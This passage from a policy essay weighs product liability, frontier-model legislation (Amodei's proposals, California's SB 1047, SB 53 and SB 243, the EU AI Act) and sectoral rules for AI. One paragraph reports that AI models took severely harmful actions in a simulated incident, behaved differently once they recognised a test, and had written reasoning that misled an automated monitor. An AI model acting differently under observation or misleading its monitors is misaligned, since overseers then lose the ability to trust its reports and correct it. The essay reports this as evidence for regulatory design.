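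Some harms have no single cause. Leicht compares AI companions and advisers with smartphones, which some people blame for worse mental health among teenagers. If that is true, the damage came from millions of phones, several social networks and the way they spread through schools. A court could not have traced it to the release of the first iPhone, and that phone would have passed a safety test.

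Liability law can adapt to some of these problems. Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction rule for negligence. If a chatbot encouraged a user to commit suicide, the jury could infer carelessness from that behaviour, so the family would not have to find the mistake in the company's development process. A stricter version would make the company prove that it had been careful. The EU's new Product Liability Directive already uses presumptions of this kind. These presumptions help a victim who knows which company to sue, but not one who has never learned that a model was involved.

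Lawsuits could also make companies less willing to test for dangers. If an internal test finds one, a plaintiff may later use the result to help prove that the company knew about it, which can lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan considers this especially worrying for AI because governments depend on developers to discover what their models can do.

Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, thinks lawsuits bring out information. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) gives the example of prescription drugs. A clinical trial cannot reveal every side effect, and fear of being sued for an inadequate warning makes the manufacturer keep watching for them after the drug goes on sale. The two arguments are compatible, because drug companies cannot avoid testing when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires evidence before it approves a drug. Where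 no regulator demands the tests, a company has more to gain from not looking for problems.

### Leicht's case for regulating inputs

Leicht agrees that AI is in many ways a normal technology, but he concludes from these gaps that treating it as a product is the wrong basis for policy.

Leicht's main reason is that restricting a model's harmful uses can also restrict its beneficial ones. The knowledge and teaching ability that make a model a good tutor can also make it useful to a criminal, and a developer cannot easily remove one use and keep the other. Product law treats each harm separately, so a company that injures one customer cannot defend itself by showing that it helped a thousand others. Leicht expects groups worried about scams, pathogens or jobs to each win a restriction, until the restrictions together stifle the technology or cause a backlash that removes useful protections too.

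He would instead regulate what goes into AI, including the companies that build models and the control of data and computing power. His programme also includes transparency duties for developers and research on keeping AI under control.

Leicht openly acknowledges that political capital is limited and that a shift to inputs means accepting "some preventable near-future harms", including some scams, job losses and crimes. This is close to what critics of species framing fear, because Leicht supports frontier rules and is advising others to spend less effort on ordinary ones. But he gives that advice without calling AI a species, so replacing the metaphor would not answer his argument. His argument is based on how general-purpose models work and how much legislation a government can pass.

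The argument doesn't fully support his advice, though. A gap in product law justifies adding a rule but doesn't justify removing one. Input rules would do nothing for a family whose child had already been harmed, and several of his examples concern badly designed product rules, which a legislature could rewrite. His advice is persuasive only if the two kinds of law compete for the same votes and staff.

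### Amodei's proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposes five principles for legislation that would cover much of what product law misses. Stanton (2026) describes the principles in detail in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models for dangers involving biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. If the risk to the public was unacceptable, the government could stop the company from training the model, using it internally or releasing it. Amodei wants a defined procedure for such decisions, so that officials could not make them arbitrarily or in secret.

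Independent evaluators would also work inside each frontier company with roughly an employee's access. The last two principles concern speed. One would prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement, perhaps by making a company wait before it used a much more capable model to develop the next one. The other would moderate how fast AI advances across the industry. Amodei opposes a complete pause, which he thinks is neither feasible nor desirable.

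These rules would apply where liability fails. A regulator could stop a dangerous training run before it caused damage that its owner could never afford to pay for. Evaluators inside OpenAI or Anthropic might have noticed that a test environment was open to the internet, and they would at least have known afterwards whose models were responsible. Amodei argues for compulsion on the grounds that one company that refuses to cooperate could endanger the public even if all the others behave well.

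His proposals would leave most everyday harm to ordinary law. A draft bill from Anthropic would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A chatbot linked to several suicides or a credit model that rejected thousands of qualified borrowers could fall below that threshold, so Congress would still need the older rules for both.

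Sacks has called these proposals regulatory capture. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that they have been poorly received outside the company. The gaps are still real, but this criticism is a reason for someone outside the company to draft the bill.

### Ordinary law already includes approval before sale

Critics of species framing can reply that the defenders have compared frontier rules only with lawsuits, which follow harm, and have left out the many sectoral rules that apply before harm occurs. Sharkey would combine advance review and lawsuits for AI, as in medicine, where the FDA reviews high-risk products before they reach patients and lawsuits deal with dangers that emerge later.

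The gaps look smaller beside this fuller version of ordinary regulation. Approval before sale can prevent harm that nobody could undo, and it doesn't depend on whether a company could pay for a disaster. Congress strengthened the drug laws in 1962 after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. Some of these laws also cover testing before a product goes on sale. A company must submit its plans to the FDA before it tries a new drug on people, and the FDA can stop the trial. An aircraft maker needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration before it flies a prototype.

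Sharkey recognises that approval suits AI imperfectly, because the regulator has to know the risks in advance and an AI product may keep changing after approval. The Regulatory Review's *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability* describes how the FDA has moved towards monitoring AI medical devices in use, because a new application for every modification would be impractical. To address the fear that approval will protect companies from lawsuits, Sharkey would let a claim proceed if it raised evidence of a risk that the agency had not considered when it approved the product.

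Approval by sector suits general-purpose models badly because, as Wang, Barocas and colleagues argued, these models have no single use and therefore no obvious agency to approve them. An agency that approved them regardless of use would be applying a frontier rule, even if it copied its procedures from drug law. The defenders are therefore right that existing ordinary rules leave a gap, though governments have long experience of filling similar gaps, as the critics point out.

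### Whether strong oversight needs a species premise

Governments license nuclear plants because an accident could ruin a region, and they certify aircraft because passengers cannot inspect an engine. Neither policy required legislatures to regard the technology as alive. Shavell's argument about companies that cannot pay applies to chemical plants as much as to AI developers, and victims of toxic waste struggled to prove what had harmed them long before anyone worried about autonomous agents.

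Amodei's own proposals support this point. In June 2026 he proposed mandatory testing modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's, according to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026). His November essay says the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. Even his limit on self-improvement relies on a prediction about what the technology could do, which someone could accept while regarding AI as a machine.

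The aircraft comparison has a limit, which gives the defenders their best remaining argument. Unlike an engine, a model may behave differently when it has evidence that it is being tested. Anthropic recreated its most serious incident in a simulation and ran newer models through it. The newer models took a severely harmful action in roughly 30 percent of runs, compared with about 80 percent for the original model. They did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about what the result meant for the real world. One of Anthropic's automated monitors would also have missed the original incident, because the model's written reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing real was at stake.

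Regulators who think of AI as an ordinary appliance might not think to look for this. They would need tests that a model could not easily distinguish from real use, and they could not assume its explanations were accurate. Thinking of the model as an agent may help them design such tests, but it isn't essential. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them, and regulators learned to test cars on the road without thinking of cars as agents. However, Volkswagen's engineers wrote the deception deliberately, whereas an AI developer may not know that its model behaves differently under test.

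A law therefore needs an accurate account of what AI systems do, including how they act without supervision and how they respond to tests. Suleyman and Clark hope that species framing will get busy people to take that account seriously. But extinction messages, the closest equivalent that has been tested, did worst in the Seismic Foundation's survey, and an aviation-style law can be explained to voters without them.

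### A design that does treat AI as a new actor

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) goes further than Amodei and bases its whole scheme on the idea that some AI systems are a new kind of participant in society. The title refers to the 800-pound gorilla that everyone in a room has to work around. The paper adds AI as a fourth "societal actor" alongside the people, the state and private enterprises.

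They stress that they are describing AI's function, not its nature, so a system can be an actor without being conscious or having rights. It counts as one if others treat its outputs as decisions, must plan around it and cannot easily bypass it. When a bank freezes an account because a fraud-detection system flagged it, they say, the bank is responding to another actor's decision. They compare this to corporations, which the law came to treat as actors without attributing minds to them.

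They argue that product law addresses individual uses or injuries but misses power that builds up across many of them. In their view, lawmakers should instead put checks and balances on AI, much as a constitution does on a government. Communities could veto some uses of AI, and permission for a system to make decisions would expire unless renewed. Humans could override AI in high-stakes fields, and the law would keep it out of criminal sentencing and asylum decisions. Oversight bodies could demand documents, and organisations that used AI would owe a duty of loyalty to the people it affected.

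An expiry date on a welfare office's use of an algorithm would force the office to keep an alternative available, which neither a lawsuit nor a safety test does. If the office has reorganised its work around the algorithm and lost the staff who could decide cases without it, compensating one wrongly rejected claimant won't restore the office's independence.

The design also counts against a general claim that such framing crowds out concern for ordinary harm. Its examples include a British system that wrongly flagged about 200,000 legitimate benefit claims as possible fraud, and the algorithm that lowered disadvantaged pupils' A-level grades in 2020. Neither system was close to superintelligence, yet Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues use the idea of a new actor to ask for more control over systems like these. They also warn that heavy-handed regulation is likely to fail.

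Most of their remedies would work equally well without a fourth actor. People and organisations would have to carry out the duties either way, because an AI system cannot hold a hearing or answer a subpoena. European data protection law has restricted some purely automated decisions since 2018 while treating the software as something an organisation uses.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues' premise matters most for liability, but they offer the least there. They mention the possibility of treating AI systems as "loci of agency" whose harmful acts would trigger compensation without proof of fault. That could help victims who cannot identify the careless party, but the United States has compensated people for certain vaccine injuries in a similar way since the 1980s without treating vaccines as agents. If a legislature based a compensation fund on the AI system's agency, companies might argue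 that the fund should pay in their place. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues say their framework does not settle who is accountable when AI causes harm and leave that question for later work.

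## Where ordinary rules and frontier rules were adopted together

If frontier rules use up the time and goodwill that ordinary rules need, legislatures should find it hard to pass both. California is the best place to check, because its legislators considered both kinds in 2024 and 2025, and their records list who supported and opposed each bill.

### SB 1047 and the split of 2024

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047, the frontier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols before training, install a way to shut the models down and submit to outside audits, according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Senate Rules Committee's analysis of the bill that replaced it. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

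The bill divided people who wanted more regulation of AI. The Center for AI Safety, Elon Musk and several prominent researchers supported it, while Meta, OpenAI and Representative Nancy Pelosi opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that usually has little in common with Meta, also opposed the bill. EFF (2024) argued that a focus on speculative catastrophe "pulls attention away from AI-enabled harms that are directly before us". Alex Hanna, who co-wrote *The AI Con*, made a similar complaint in KQED's *How California Lawmakers’ AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*. Hanna would have preferred a ban on facial recognition in criminal investigations.

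Some people on each side of the split welcomed the other side's bills. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, which was lobbying for a bill against AI discrimination, told the same reporters that SB 1047 marked important progress. Joep Meindertsma, who runs the campaign group Pause AI, was happy that so many other AI bills had passed alongside it.

Those other bills are a problem for the claim that SB 1047 took attention from present harms. SB 1047 dominated the debate but failed. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) said he had signed over a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" from AI in the previous 30 days. KQED describes several that the legislature had passed with far less publicity, including bills on election deepfakes, AI-generated child abuse images and state agencies' use of AI.

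Newsom's reasons also favoured ordinary regulation. He objected that SB 1047 did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, and that it could give the public a "false sense of security". But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

A group can ask legislators to focus on present harms instead and still oppose many of the laws they write about those harms. EFF, for example, also objected to two of the deepfake laws that Newsom signed that year, and a federal judge suspended one of them on free speech grounds within a month.

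### The two laws of 2025

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice on frontier models. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency from developers, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener put these ideas into a new bill, SB 53. An Assembly analysis, *SB 53* (California Legislature), called it "much narrower than its predecessor". Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) presented the law as a response to the experts' report.

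Two weeks later he signed SB 243, on companion chatbots. Its main author, Senator Steve Padilla, had pointed to the death of Megan Garcia's son as evidence that the law was falling behind. The table compares the two laws, with final votes from LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) and LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025):

| | SB 53 | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, with most duties limited to those earning over $500 million a year | Anyone who offers companion chatbots to users in California |
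| Main duties | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents | Maintain a protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content, and tell users they are talking to AI if they could be misled |
| Extra protection | Employees who report catastrophic risks | Known minors, who get reminders to take a break every three hours |
| Enforcement | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
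| Assembly vote | 59–7 | 59–1 |
| Senate vote | 29–8 | 33–3 |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps create a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. Species framing usually dramatises this last scenario, but the statute regulates it without treating AI as a new kind of being. It describes an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system", the same phrase that the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) uses for chatbots.

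The laws barely overlap. A family whose child died after talking to a chatbot could not rely on SB 53, because one death is far below its threshold, and SB 243 does not cover stolen models or biological weapons. Both laws' duties apply in addition to those in other laws. SB 53 also does not limit existing rights or remedies, so a developer that has published its safety plan can still face a product liability claim. In the same session, legislators strengthened liability by passing AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy.

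The two kinds of rule could still compete for enforcement resources. The state's Department of Justice expected SB 53 to cost it $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, mostly for eight staff in its Consumer Protection Section. It told legislators it could not absorb these costs and would need new money. If the state does not provide enough, lawyers who would otherwise pursue dishonest sellers may have to review frontier developers' safety plans. The estimate is probably too high for the final law, since a late amendment sent incident reports to the state's emergency services office instead. But the distraction argument predicts this kind of shift in staff within institutions, and the experiments on headlines could not have detected it.

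### Who backed both laws

SB 53 had 48 registered supporters in September 2025. They included the Future of Life Institute, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the AI Futures Project, as well as trade unions, the privacy group Oakland Privacy and the children's group Common Sense Media. The coalition was much broader than one would have expected from the quarrel over SB 1047.

SB 243 began with a smaller group of supporters. California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 243* (2025) lists eight that July, and four of them also backed SB 53, the frontier bill: Common Sense Media, Tech Oversight California, the Transparency Coalition and the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy. Groups concerned with children and consumers registered support for SB 53, but none of the organisations devoted to existential risk was listed as supporting SB 243. Their absence may only mean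 that small organisations save their staff for their own subject, but it fits indifference better than it fits the hope that fear of AI catastrophe creates active support for ordinary rules.

The legislators supported each other's bills more. Wiener voted for SB 243 when it passed the Senate in June, a week after Padilla voted for SB 53.

The bills also shared opponents: the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed both. Another industry group, the Chamber of Progress, objected that SB 53 would make companies prepare for hypothetical risks instead of "addressing actual, demonstrable harms". EFF made almost the same argument, but the Chamber of Progress represents companies that a rule on demonstrable harms would bind. SB 243 was such a rule, and TechNet's coalition objected to its broad definitions and to letting injured users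 sue.

Some supporters of SB 243 used language close to the "new species" framing. The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics wrote that chatbots are "not just tools, but persuasive agents". Unlike Suleyman and Harari, the pediatricians made this point to support warnings and limits for a consumer product.

SB 243 lost much of its strength before it passed. The July version would have required independent audits, reminders every three hours for all users, and steps against features that encourage compulsive use. Amendments on 4 September removed the audits, limited the reminders to known minors and exempted many video games and smart speakers. Tech Oversight withdrew its support over what it called "industry-friendly exemptions", according to California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025). California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 243* (2025) lists only three registered supporters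 as of 10 September, although the Transparency Coalition still thanked Padilla in a statement published by the Office of Senator Padilla. The amendments answered complaints that TechNet and its allies had made about SB 243 itself. Nothing in these records connects the amendments with SB 53.

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom also vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill on children's chatbots, because he feared it could amount to a ban on minors using them. The next year, on 31 August 2026, the Assembly passed SB 1119, another bill on children's safety with companion chatbots, and sent it back to the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026).

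### The discrimination bill that failed the same day

The best Californian evidence for crowding out is AB 1018, a bill that did not pass. It would have required developers to check AI for bias in areas such as employment, finance and housing, and given people a right to appeal automated decisions. Its author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, withdrew it on 12 September 2025, the day the Assembly passed SB 53.

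Bauer-Kahan presented SB 53 to the Assembly herself, so she evidently did not regard it as a rival to AB 1018, though a critic could say the legislature chose imaginary disasters over real discrimination. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) attributes AB 1018's failure partly to the industry's objections.

Her previous attempt, AB 2930, had failed in 2024 for similar reasons. A Senate committee narrowed it to employment, where state agencies were already drafting rules, and she withdrew it. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied against both AB 2930 and SB 1047. But nearly 100 companies from other industries also opposed AB 2930, including the health insurer Blue Shield of California, the dating company Bumble and the drug maker Pfizer.

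This difference probably explains more than species framing does. A frontier rule applies to a few developers, while a rule on discrimination applies to every insurer, landlord or employer that uses the software, and they can all hire lobbyists. SB 53 was easier to pass because it required little of a few very rich companies. AB 1018 would have been just as hard to pass without SB 53, unless Bauer-Kahan could have used the time she gave to SB 53 to win over AB 1018's opponents, and nobody has shown that she could have.

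### How many state laws concern frontier models

Counts of laws suggest that frontier rules are a small share of what legislators pass. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) reports that California enacted more than a dozen AI laws in 2025. Frontier rules made up none of the state's AI laws in 2024 and, if SB 53 is the only 2025 law about catastrophic risk, less than a tenth of them in 2025.

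Laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models made up an even smaller share nationally, about 2 percent. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that 38 states adopted or enacted in 2025. Only California and New York passed laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models, and New York's governor signed its RAISE Act that December. The law firm Manatt counted 33 new state laws on AI in health care that year. Most states already had some law on deepfakes, and a handful passed their first rules on chatbots. Broad rules on AI in employment did badly, and Newsom vetoed one of them.

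These figures come from trackers that define an AI law differently, so they can't be added together, and the shares are approximate. The counts also give a one-paragraph amendment on fake nude images the same weight as a statute that regulates every employer in the state. They don't measure enforcement, and they leave out bills such as AB 1018. They do show that frontier rules don't make up most enacted AI laws, but talk of AI as a new species could still be displacing the hardest ordinary rules.

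### Hawley, Blumenthal and Durbin

In Congress, the same senators have proposed both kinds of rule. At a hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, reminded Sam Altman that he had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal called his own "biggest nightmare".

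That September, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a plan that combined licences for advanced models with a right to sue AI companies and protections for children. In 2025 they and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, split similar ideas among separate bills:

| Bill | Sponsors | Introduced | What it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley and Blumenthal | 29 September 2025 | Make developers submit advanced models to the Department of Energy, which would evaluate dangers such as loss of control |
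| AI LEAD Act | Durbin and Hawley | 29 September 2025 | Treat AI systems as products and let victims and attorneys general sue over defects |
| GUARD Act | Hawley and Blumenthal | 28 October 2025 | Ban AI companions for minors and make chatbots disclose that they are not human |

None of the three bills appears to have become law, so they are better evidence about their sponsors than about Congress. A senator can introduce any number of bills without choosing between them, and the trade-offs come when party leaders decide which ones get a vote. Even so, if taking loss of control seriously made legislators lose interest in ordinary harm, the effect should have shown up early in Hawley, but he proposed a test for loss of control and a product liability law on the same day.

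The two bills of 29 September could also help each other, depending on how many test results officials publish. A family suing under the AI LEAD Act would have to show that a product was defective or that its maker was careless. If government tests had already found the same fault, the family could use the results as evidence. But the Risk Evaluation Act provides for classified testing, and the family could not cite results that remained classified.

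Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a different approach in September 2026, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to a November article in Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. The magazine argues that this would also make some of today's AI illegal. Such a ban would prohibit the systems it covered instead of addressing how to use them safely.

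Sanders also remains concerned about ordinary harm. In October 2025, his staff on the Senate committee that deals with labour warned in a report that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years.

### The two tracks of the EU AI Act

The European Union put both kinds of rule into one law. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal treated AI much like machinery or toys, whose makers must check them against safety requirements before sale. It focused on risky uses such as hiring and credit and had no separate duties for general-purpose models. Negotiators added these duties after ChatGPT appeared.

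In November 2023, a few weeks before the deadline for a deal, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for frontier models, partly to protect their own AI companies, and the dispute threatened to block the EU's entire AI Act. This shows that a frontier rule can endanger ordinary ones, though the danger came from governments that thought the frontier rule too strict, not from a loss of interest in regulating AI in hiring or credit. The negotiators compromised in December, and the European Parliament approved both sets of rules by 523 votes to 46 the following March.

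The first track requires a company that sells a high-risk system to manage its risks, use suitable data, document how it works and make human oversight possible. The second track requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and have a copyright policy. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for and reduce serious dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations.

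Suppose a small firm in Lyon uses an American company's model to build and sell software that ranks job applicants. The software is a high-risk system, so the firm has to meet the duties on the first track. But the firm did not train the model and cannot discover all of its weaknesses. The second track therefore requires the American company to give the firm enough information to understand the model's abilities and limits and to comply with the law. This rule on the model directly supports a sectoral rule, which no part of California's SB 53 does.

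The support is useful only when both tracks are in force, and the Digital Omnibus has postponed the firm's own duties.

The Act's idea of systemic risk is broad. Its preamble mentions models that copy themselves or escape human control, but also disinformation and harmful discrimination. The official code of practice for these models is narrower. An early draft from November 2024 listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers would have to assess. The final version from July 2025 names four risks that developers must always consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Discrimination may still count as a further risk, but developers have more freedom to decide that it does not apply.

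This is a modest example of what the critics fear, because an ordinary harm was removed from a list while loss of control stayed on it. The usual defence is that the high-risk track deals with discrimination. That division of labour is reasonable only once the track is in force.

### Herbosch's argument against a forced choice

Maarten Herbosch, a law professor at KU Leuven and research scholar at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks debates about AI law rest on two false oppositions. The title of *Beyond the False Dichotomy* (Herbosch, 2026) refers to the first, between innovation on one side and safety and ethics on the other. The second, between today's AI and the AI of the future, is closer to the dispute over species framing. In a footnote, Herbosch describes the difference between AI ethics and AI safety as largely one of emphasis.

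Herbosch thinks some kinds of alarm can do harm. Some legal scholars attribute the abilities of hypothetical future systems to existing ones, and then conclude that existing law cannot cope. This exceptionalism can make it seem that no human is responsible for what an opaque machine does, and it can lead scholars to overlook the compromises already in older laws. Herbosch finds a milder form useful because it reveals gaps that lawmakers can fill without discarding the rest of the law.

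The article therefore argues that even frontier rules, which legislators write with future AI in mind, should ideally also solve problems that present AI causes. SB 53 mostly fails this demanding test because it applies only to catastrophic risks from the largest models. The EU's requirement that developers share information with firms that build on their models does better, because the same documents can help a regulator investigate loss of control and help a firm check its hiring software for bias.

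Herbosch nevertheless considers the AI Act too sweeping and a failure overall, but thinks an American moratorium on state AI laws would err in the opposite direction. Herbosch prefers a few narrow procedural duties, such as documentation and clear responsibility, built on existing liability and discrimination law. These might provide most of the safety with little of the burden.

The two agendas are compatible in principle, as the argument shows, but a legislature may still not carry out both. Bauer-Kahan's bills failed even though they were compatible with everything California passed.

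### A consumer case built on extinction warnings

The consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. Claims Journal reported that month that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing more advanced models. Few frontier rules would go that far, but the plaintiffs are suing under California's law against unfair business practices, which consumers normally use against misleading prices or hidden fees.

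Their evidence includes company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. One test that California courts use for unfairness weighs a practice's harm against its benefits. An executive's public statement that the product might end civilisation is useful evidence of harm, and the company will find it awkward to call the danger absurd. Osborne expected such warnings to win companies gentler treatment under ordinary law, but here opponents are using them to bring a claim under that law.

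The suit faces serious obstacles. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice, which is hard to do for a catastrophe that has not happened. The California Supreme Court made this easier for organisations in 2023, when it held that a group can qualify if it had to divert staff time to counter the practice. A judge may also decide that legislators should settle whether the world should build more powerful AI. Finally, a warning is not proof, and the companies can answer that they expressed an honest fear about an uncertain future, and that telling the public about a risk is the opposite of deceiving it.

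Even a failed suit could give executives a reason to stop warning about dangers, because lawyers could quote their warnings in court. The public would then learn less about the dangers that companies foresee. SB 53 limits how much companies could withhold by requiring large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new frontier model. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about those risks.
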